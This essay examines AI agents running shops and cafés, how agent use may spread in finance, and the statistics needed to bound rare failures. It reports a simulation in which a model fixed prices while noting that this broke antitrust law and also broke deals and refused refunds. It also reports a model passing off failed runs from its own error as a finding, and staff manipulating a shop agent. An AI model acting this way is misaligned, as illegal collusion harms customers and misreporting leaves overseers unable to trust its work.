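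The benchmark was roughly right about agents' general ability. It suggested that they could keep a business going for a long time but would run it much less profitably than a skilled person, and the real businesses are consistent with that. It was less useful for predicting whether the businesses would make money, because the simulation supplies customers and a real café has to attract them. Good restocking can't make up for selling fewer than ten items a day.

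Almost no evidence exists on whether a model with a higher score runs a better shop, because nobody has had several models run similar shops under similar conditions. The closest case is the café's move to GPT-5.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used that model's Vending-Bench results to mock Anthropic, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. The café was still failing under GPT-5.5 in June. One café with a bad start can't settle the question, but this case doesn't support the idea that a good score leads to a good business.

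The current benchmark also can't be credited with predicting the failures in Project Vend. Andon Labs based some of the hazards in this second version on problems that agents had already encountered in real deployments.

Recent simulations have produced behaviour that has not appeared in the shops. In a test described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure is not comparable with the $63,000 estimate because the machines were competing with each other. AI Breakfast also reports that Opus 5 denied refunds, broke agreements with its rivals and organised price-fixing while noting that this violated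 antitrust law.

This looks like a reversal, because Claudius gave refunds to almost anyone who asked. Petersson has said that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and pursue goals, which would explain the change. But the models may also have treated the simulation as a game, and Luna, which ran on an older model, was if anything too patient with an employee who was late. No two agent-run shops have yet competed with each other outside the simulation, so we don't know whether they would fix prices there. A higher score is also not reassuring if the model got part of it by breaking the law.

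### How much these cases can support

The evidence comes from very few businesses, and the companies that ran them had reasons to publicise them. Andon Labs earns most of its money testing models for AI developers, and a café run by an AI is good advertising for that work. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing, and concedes that reporting on it helps the company.

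The dismissal shows how publicity can distort the record. In a tweet quoted by Pirate Wires, Andon Labs announced that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". In its longer account, the company explained that Luna had needed a nudge from its human operators. Readers who saw only the tweet would have thought the agent more independent than it was.

Publicity also affects which mistakes we hear about. Eggs that might explode get more attention than a correct order for milk, so the published anecdotes probably exaggerate how strange the agents' typical decisions are. The anecdotes can show that a type of failure happens, but not how often. Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, but Andon Labs has not published the share that were wrong. Anthropic has the opposite incentive, since it sells the model and benefits from a story of improvement, although its reports are candid about what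 went wrong.

Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers, since many of them were trying to make Claudius misbehave, for example by giving them a free tungsten cube. Their success probably overstates how often an ordinary shop would be cheated. It is better evidence about businesses that attract fraud, where people have more to gain from manipulating an agent and are less likely to report what they found.

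Human help, by contrast, kept some of the mistakes from going further, so the recorded losses probably understate what the agents would have lost alone. Staff approved Claudius's purchases, stopped the onion contract and removed the false chief executive. In San Francisco, Andon Labs guaranteed the workers' pay and reviewed the dismissal, so that no employee's income depended on Luna's judgement alone. The baristas in Stockholm told Mona about the missing stove and put its oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Outsiders also had to deal with the mistakes, including officials who received emails under false names, and Willison criticises the experiments for burdening people who had not agreed to take part.

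## Whether use will spread from cheap mistakes to costly ones

Few firms would hand a whole business to an agent, as Andon Labs did. Firms are more likely to bring agents into finance, supply chains and robotics one task at a time. The argument that they will do so has four premises: agents that do well in one field will do well in others, people who use agents come to trust them, competition rewards firms that delegate more, and rules and habits adapt. If a person still approves the work, firms can start using agents even if little more than the first premise holds. Agents will gain much authority only if all four hold to some degree.

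The best-known case against rapid spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and predict that adoption will stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences. They accept that AI methods can improve very quickly, but argue that it takes much longer for companies to turn those methods into products and for people to change how they work.

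### Whether ability carries over

METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured in human working hours, that the model can complete half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Because this trend might not hold elsewhere, METR also examined other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude.

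If agents improve as fast in other fields as they do in software, a shorter horizon in those fields only means a delay. Suppose the horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in software. It would have to double between six and seven times to reach software's present level. That would take just under four years at one doubling every seven months, or about two years at the latest rate of one every 3.6 months.

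That latest rate comes from METR's November update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They did much worse when the work called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

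The difference probably comes in part from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model when it succeeds. It works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

The delay may also be growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they rest on general benchmark scores rather than METR's own tests of the same models. But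 if the growth rates really differ, the two-year estimate above is too short.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own employees' work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new hire, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of it if an employee had submitted it.

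None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard either, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Even the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability fell short. A top general score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do the work of one office, let alone a bank. That may soon change, however, and Hong and colleagues expect models to meet the standard on more tasks as they improve.

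Skill at software has also failed to carry over to a closely related job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

The premise about ability is therefore strong for work that someone can specify and check, such as matching invoices to payments. Banks and logistics firms have a lot of this work. The premise is weaker for judgements such as whether a supplier is about to fail. Epoch's tests provide little evidence about robotics, since all the tasks were office work.

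### Trust and the cost of checking

Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do, which suggests that trust grows with use. But Anthropic warns in a footnote to its February study that adoption in other fields may not follow the same pattern as in software. A programmer can run code and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take significant effort, so trust could grow more slowly. Anthropic adds in another footnote that where checking takes the same expertise as doing the work, people may be slower to stop approving each action, or may supervise agents in some other way.

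The effort needed to check that work is right is its verification cost. Suppose a task takes a person h hours and checking an agent's version takes v hours. The agent gets the task wrong with probability p, and the person then has to redo it. If the check catches every error, the average number of hours saved per task is:

h − v − ph

Suppose a software task and a tax task each take a person four hours, and an agent gets one in five such tasks wrong, which a person must then redo. If the programmer can test the code in 15 minutes, the agent saves nearly three hours on average. If the tax adviser needs three hours to review the return, the agent saves only 12 minutes. Even a perfect agent would save the adviser only an hour if the review continued. To save much more than that, the adviser has to check less. Slow checking therefore makes agents less attractive at first, but once a firm uses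 them, it also gives the firm a reason to drop the checks.

Some errors are hard to find because everything the answer says is correct. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on tax work, includes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether it would be better to complete a sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly replied that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But owners must have lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale, so she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The agent didn't mention this deadline, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer. To notice the omission, a reviewer would have had to know the rule and think about what else could go wrong, not just check each sentence.

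Such errors may become more typical as models improve. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which someone who read only the conclusions could easily have believed.

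Experience is also a poor basis for trust if mistakes stay hidden. A programmer often learns within minutes that code is broken, while a tax client may not learn about a missed deadline for years. Until then, the adviser sees more and more satisfied clients and may reasonably start to review the agent's work less, even though its error rate has not changed.

Organizations can still come to trust agents one task at a time. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Firms can also make work easier to check, for example by comparing an agent's payments with the bank's records or blocking orders above a set size. These checks catch only errors that someone anticipated, but that may be enough for many routine tasks.

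### Whether competition rewards delegation

Competition could push firms to delegate before they have good reason to trust their agents. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that AI may be useful enough for early adopters to outcompete more cautious firms. These early adopters could be nimble start-ups or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. If one tax firm stops reviewing the returns its agent prepares, it saves three hours on each and can cut its prices immediately. Its rivals have to respond long before anyone knows how many returns were wrong.

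Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. In a passage that *Lab vs. Life* quotes, they call letting AI complete larger tasks from start to finish "an ever-present temptation", but they expect the safety risks to hold firms back. Their argument is convincing where a firm soon pays for its own mistakes. A retailer whose agent orders the wrong stock loses money within weeks and has a strong reason to restore the checks. The incentive is weaker when the harm appears years later or falls on someone else. Liability law can make the firm pay eventually, but not if it has gone bankrupt.

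There is little evidence for this premise so far. Most of the production systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025 ran for only a few steps before a human intervened, although many belonged to firms in competitive industries. Andon Labs gave its agents much more freedom, but neither its café nor its San Francisco shop had made a profit at last report, so they put little competitive pressure on nearby businesses. The evidence would be much stronger if a firm removed human review, cut its prices and stayed in business for several years.

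### Whether rules and habits adapt

For an earlier study, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 systems that use machine learning to predict what individual people will do and make decisions about them. The systems predict, for example, who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables. None use transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and agents. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption in these fields lags decades behind innovation, and they consider safety a major reason. When a model is complex and hard to interpret, its developers can't easily anticipate how it will behave in every setting where people might use it.

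Their main example is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company. The tool predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the variables in the model was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This variable predicted sepsis well in past records because doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, but it was useless for an early warning, since a doctor who has prescribed them already suspects an infection.

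The example also fits poorly with the claim that adoption is slow where errors do serious harm, since hospitals installed the tool before anyone had found the problem. But they left treatment decisions to doctors, so the case suggests that a poorly tested system can enter a high-stakes field quickly if it only gives advice. Caution may also explain less of the delay than the list of 50 systems suggests. Agencies may have kept their old regressions because newer models predicted crime or maltreatment little better.

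Narayanan and Kapoor's other main reason is regulation. The Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices in the United States, and the EU's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk systems. Rules can also become stricter after a failure. They cite the circuit breakers that followed the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators may therefore adapt to agents by restricting them.

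Habits change slowly even where safety isn't a concern. Factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because the large gains came only when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI had a similarly modest start. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

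Critics reply that electricity is the wrong comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, argues that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread widely within years. It also objects that the 2024 survey left out companies' direct use of models through APIs. *Lab vs. Life* adds that factory owners had to reorganise work around electricity, whereas AI might adapt itself to an existing job. An agent that can read a firm's emails and use its current software needs less reorganisation than an electric motor did. But the firm must still decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, and that decision matters more as the agent gets more authority.

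Part of the original essay is now out of date. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest. According to a response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code has since written about 90% of its own code, and some companies write very little code by hand. This only slightly weakens their prediction about serious errors, since programmers can usually catch and undo mistakes. The response largely accepts the essay's arguments about slow institutions. Its main objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about how much AI will eventually change the world, which is a separate question from how soon banks will let agents move money.

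Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, commenting on METR's update in November 2026, welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and wanted much more work on the question.

Even a small change to an AI system can take weeks of engineering. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found that the change took almost no effort. They were replacing only one part of a working system, so a firm that gives an agent a new job should expect more trouble. Still, nearly half of the companies made the change. Frequent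 model changes also make it harder to build trust, since some of the experience employees gain with a system is with a model it no longer uses.

### Why agents started in software

There is more evidence on agent use in software than in any other field, but that evidence has a selection problem. Software engineers were the first to build agents and use them at scale, and their work tolerates errors unusually well. Their heavy use of agents therefore reflects that tolerance as well as the agents' ability.

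Suppose an agent saves $50 of labour on each task and nobody checks its work. It is worth using if its error rate multiplied by the cost of an error is less than $50. If an error costs $100, the error rate has to be below 50%, and if an error costs $10,000, it has to be below 0.5%. Widespread use on tasks where an error costs $100 therefore implies only that the agent probably gets fewer than half of them wrong. Agents with error rates of 40% and 0.1% would both be popular for those tasks, but only the more accurate one would be worth using where an error costs $10,000.

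Easy checking makes software an even less reliable guide to high-stakes fields, because it also helps developers train the models. Programmers can use automatic tests to decide whether to accept an agent's code, and developers can use them during training to give the model feedback on whether it succeeded. Software agents are therefore both unusually capable and unusually easy to supervise, and the usage figures don't separate the two effects. A field where feedback is slow and errors are serious has neither advantage.

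The same selection happens within every new field. Banks will probably start with jobs like the memo drafting at Bank of Singapore, where a person reviews the drafts before anyone relies on them. If those jobs go well, the bank will have good evidence that agents can draft memos, but little evidence about whether they can approve loans.

Even so, some agents may already be accurate enough for work where mistakes do more harm, and firms may be holding back out of habit. Finding out requires measuring how often agents get that work wrong, because their popularity in software doesn't show how accurate they would be elsewhere.

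### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. This growth does not guarantee wide adoption, because a share can double several times and still stop at a low level.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve:

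s(t) = K / (1 + Ae^(−rt))

Here s is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and A sets the starting point. The share grows almost exponentially while it is far below K, and its growth slows as it approaches K.

Suppose agents do 1% of the tasks in some field, about 2% a year later and about 4% the year after that. The table shows two logistic curves that both start at 1% and reach 2% after a year, one with a ceiling of 10% and the other with a ceiling of 90%.

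| Years from start | Share with a 10% ceiling | Share with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 14.2% |
| 6 | 9.4% | 39.1% |
| 8 | 9.9% | 68.3% |

After two years, the curves differ by only 0.4 percentage points, and a survey that rounded to whole numbers would report 4% for both. Real surveys of agent use are much less precise than that, as the conflicting figures for finance show. By the fourth year, one curve is nearly twice as high as the other, so observers who waited that long could tell them apart.

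Even then, they would learn only the ceiling under current conditions. The ceiling moves if agents make fewer errors, checking gets cheaper or a regulator changes its rules. Adoption that has levelled off at 10% could start rising again, and a serious accident could push it down.

### Presence and authority

Agents will very probably become common in finance and supply chains. Both fields have plenty of work that a person can specify clearly and check easily, and agents are already good at much of it. Firms can also use agents there without settling the hardest questions about trust or liability, because an employee can approve the result. This is compatible with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and supervising AI, though they would expect the change to take longer than their critics do. The argument that agents will become common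 in robotics has to rest on evidence about machines in physical settings, because skill at coding and office work is weak evidence of how well a robot will handle a crate.

How much authority agents will get is much harder to predict from early use. It will probably grow first for actions that are easy to check and reverse, including many inside banks and hospitals. The growth of agents in software is weak evidence for or against their gaining authority over irreversible actions where mistakes do serious harm. When such work is hard to check, firms have a reason to keep agents out of it, but firms that already use agents are also tempted to stop checking. Which effect is stronger will depend largely on who bears the losses from mistakes and how soon.

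The share of firms using agents could therefore end up far from the share of tasks that agents do alone. For example, nine in ten banks might use agents but let them act alone on one task in ten. *Lab vs. Life* describes how closely people supervise agents as something to monitor and also as a choice, since firms and governments can set different levels of supervision for a password reset and a large payment.

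## What a trial record can prove about rare, serious failures

Before a firm lets an agent make large payments alone, it will want to know how often the agent will get one badly wrong. A long record with no serious failures is reassuring, but it can't rule out failures that are too rare to appear in a trial but still common enough to ruin the firm.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has made n purchases without a serious failure. Let p be the chance of a serious failure in any one purchase, and assume that this chance never changes and that the purchases are independent of each other. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the largest value they can't rule out satisfies:

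(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is:

p ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

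After 10,000 clean purchases, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the firm then has the agent make a million purchases a day, the record is compatible with 300 serious failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but 10,000 clean purchases don't establish that. The firm would need 3 million clean purchases to bring the bound down to one failure a day. If exactly one of the first 10,000 purchases had failed, the bound would be about 4.7 in 10,000.

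An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 actions has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 actions without a failure, so more than a third of firms that ran such a trial would see no failures.

The bound is sometimes wrong, since it accepts a 5% risk of error. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent* (2026), a study of tests for agents that use tools, contains an accidental example. In one test, a scheduler that chose at random had exactly a 1 in 70 chance of success on each attempt, but it failed all 256 times, which had about a 2.5% chance of happening. The upper bound from the rule of three would have been 1.2%, below the true success rate of 1.4%.

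### How long a trial would have to be

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before AI agents existed. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could show that software met a target like this. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about the software in advance and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

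t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a record of a billion hours without failure, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. Developers can test agents faster by running thousands of copies in simulation, but simulated purchases are useful evidence only if real purchases fail for the same reasons.

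Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves the software less. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

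*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

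These are the best cases, because even cars that are safer than human drivers will sometimes kill people. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the failure rate itself, rather than only an upper limit on it. To estimate a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a developer has to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even longer, because they would drive more miles before causing 96 deaths.

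The same two formulas give the number of actions an agent would need:

| Failure rate | Clean actions needed to show the rate is no higher | Actions needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 96 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 96 billion |

A busy shopping agent could reach the first two rows fairly quickly. An agent that approves 50 large loans a year would need six years without a failure just to show that it fails no more than once in 100 decisions.

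### What other evidence can add

A firm may know something about an agent's safety before the trial starts. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) redid the RAND calculation for engineers with this kind of prior knowledge. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident, before any road tests, that their car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. To be cautious, the method assumes that if they are wrong, the car is only slightly less safe than a human driver, because that is the hardest shortfall to detect in tests.

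The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and have to rise to 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each clean mile raises them slightly, because the worse car would have been more likely to kill someone by then. Reaching 19 to 1 takes 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the engineers start only 10% confident, the odds begin at 1 to 9, and the car needs 476 million clean miles. So prior evidence can eliminate most of the testing, but if that evidence is weak, the car can need more miles than the standard formula suggests. Even the confident engineers can never use clean miles to show that the car is more than 100 times as safe as a human, because they began with no evidence for a claim that strong.

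It is hard to justify 90% confidence that a complex system will meet its target. A developer's short record of successful products is weak evidence. If n earlier products all met the target and we knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After eight successes, the ninth product still has a 10% chance of missing. A mathematical proof is better evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave out whatever causes the accident.

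The most promising source of prior confidence is a simple safety mechanism that engineers can check separately. Zhao and colleagues suggest a system that brings a self-driving car to a safe stop without relying on machine learning. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent is a payment service that rejects any order above $500. This takes a few lines of ordinary code, which are much easier to check than a language model. The agent could still make many bad purchases of $499, so the firm also needs a daily limit. Together, the two limits cap the loss however the model behaves.

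Even simple mechanisms can fail, so British nuclear guidance at the time of Littlewood and Strigini's paper told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety systems.

### Whether the trials were really independent

The rule of three treats 10,000 purchases as 10,000 separate tests. Suppose the agent made 100 purchases from each of 100 suppliers, and fails badly only when a supplier's website confuses it. If the first purchase from a supplier goes well, the other 99 probably will too. The trial then contains about 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100.

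That is an extreme case, but milder dependence also matters. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected what a tester could safely conclude. Outcomes are especially likely to be dependent across copies of one agent because the copies share a model, which can be costly if they all act in the same market.

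Failures can also depend on each other because the damage from one step stays in place. Suppose a serious failure takes four steps, and each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of succeeding. If every miss sends the agent back to the start, the chance of completing all four steps in 100 attempts is about one in a million. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is nearly 2%. For example, a false bank account in a supplier database stays there until someone notices, and any later payment could go to it.

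Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how much the conclusion from a test with no successes depends on whether failed attempts erase the agent's progress. Evaluators often test whether an agent can complete a dangerous task by placing the agent at the start of each step and letting it try a few times. If it fails all ten tries at each of four steps, the results can support a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. That claim holds for 169 attempts if every failure erases the agent's progress, but for only 10 if progress survives. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test can't show.

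### Whether the tasks were the same and people noticed the failures

An agent's failure rate depends on the mix of work it does. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 clean purchases were of industrial equipment from abroad, and the rest were office supplies. The bound for the whole mix is still 3 in 10,000, but the ten equipment purchases can't rule out a failure rate of 26% for that kind of purchase. If the firm then puts the agent in charge of importing equipment, almost none of its record will be relevant. Littlewood and Strigini saw this with ordinary software. Its reliability varied greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to calculate one site's rate from another's.

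A clean record also depends on how many serious failures the people or systems checking it notice. If they notice a share d of them, the chance that a purchase has a noticed failure is p × d, and the bound on p becomes 3/(n × d). In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% stopped an obviously dangerous command. If a firm's reviewers noticed serious failures at that rate, 10,000 purchases with no reported failure could still mean a failure rate as high as 22 in 10,000, or 2,200 failures a day at a million daily purchases. Delay has a similar effect, because a later audit may find failures in purchases that the firm now counts as clean.

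Supervision can hide failures too. When a person takes over from a self-driving car, its developer logs a "disengagement", but Zhao and colleagues warn against using the rate of these to measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. As a car improves, its driver may also pay less attention, so a falling rate could mean the car is safer or the driver is less alert. If regulators rewarded a low rate, developers would have a reason to reduce interventions whether or not the cars became safer.

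### What a model update does to the record

All of these calculations assume that the agent stays the same. Companies often replace the model behind an agent, and the new version may have faults that the old one did not. If a shop's agent makes 100 purchases a day and gets a new model every three months, no version will complete more than about 9,000 purchases. Even with a perfect record, the bound on each version's failure rate would not fall below about 1 in 3,000. Waymo's driverless cars have now covered a distance similar to RAND's 275 million miles, but they used more than one version of the software.

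A new version usually has much in common with the one before it, so it would be wasteful to discard the old record completely. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of that record a cautious assessor can keep. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver.

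| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one | Extra clean miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

An assessor who is 80% confident that the update did no harm therefore requires more than twice as many miles from the new version as from the old one. The old version began with strong evidence from its design, while the only evidence for the new version is that it is probably no worse than the old one.

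Extending the old version's record would not solve this. Failure-free miles by the old version are not evidence against the possibility that it was extremely safe and the update broke something. Past a certain point, a longer old record increases the number of miles the new version needs, because it makes that possibility a better explanation of the evidence.

A long trend of improvement has the same weakness. If the last ten updates each reduced the error rate, a forecaster would expect the next one to reduce it too. But if that update introduces a dangerous fault, the forecaster will keep underestimating the risk until the fault causes a failure. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs. A bad fix can do unlimited harm, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards.

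Agents are harder to keep stable than most software because their owners control only part of the system. A supplier may redesign its website, or the model's developer may retire it. A firm can at least log the version of each part, rerun a fixed set of difficult tasks after every change, and lower the agent's spending limit until the new version has its own track record. Rerunning old tasks will catch the return of a known fault but is less likely to reveal a new one.

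### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Developers have better tools than counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model had not yet given one. A few queries were much riskier than the rest, and the highest risk grew predictably with the number of queries. The researchers could therefore use the ten riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the highest risk in a much larger deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

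In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a copy of a model so that it failed more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular bad output, each appearance of that output counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one type of event with a probability below one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

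This weakens the argument that measuring rare failures requires an impossible number of trials. But the 2026 experiments held the prompt fixed and used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The 2025 forecasts relied on people asking the same mix of questions after release as in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also made reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but those queries came from the same pool as the test queries. A purchasing agent meets new suppliers, new scams and changed websites. Someone also has to decide in advance which outputs count as failures. Studying the model's outputs alone would not have revealed that PocketOS would lose its backups along with its database.

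### Whether small failures foretell large ones

Low-stakes work produces many small failures, which would be useful evidence if they could predict the serious failures missing from the record. The best-known argument that they can comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In a 1931 book on industrial accidents, Heinrich estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that they could predict serious accidents by counting minor ones, and prevent them by reducing the number of minor ones.

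Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the records behind them have not survived. A single ratio is also implausible across different kinds of work, since falls from a roof often kill people and paper cuts almost never do. Heinrich's ratio was about groups of similar accidents, where the same slip might cause a bruise or a broken skull depending on luck. It makes much less sense when managers apply it to all the accidents on a site combined.

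Later evidence suggests that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of recorded injuries in private industry fell by over 40% between 2003 and 2018, while the rate of fatal injuries among workers fell by little more than 10%. If deaths were a fixed share of all accidents, the two rates should have fallen together. Some of the gap may come from firms reporting fewer minor injuries, which would make a low count of them an even worse guide to deaths.

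The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is an example of this mistake. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A drop in injuries such as slips and falls is very weak evidence about whether a tower will overflow with flammable liquid.

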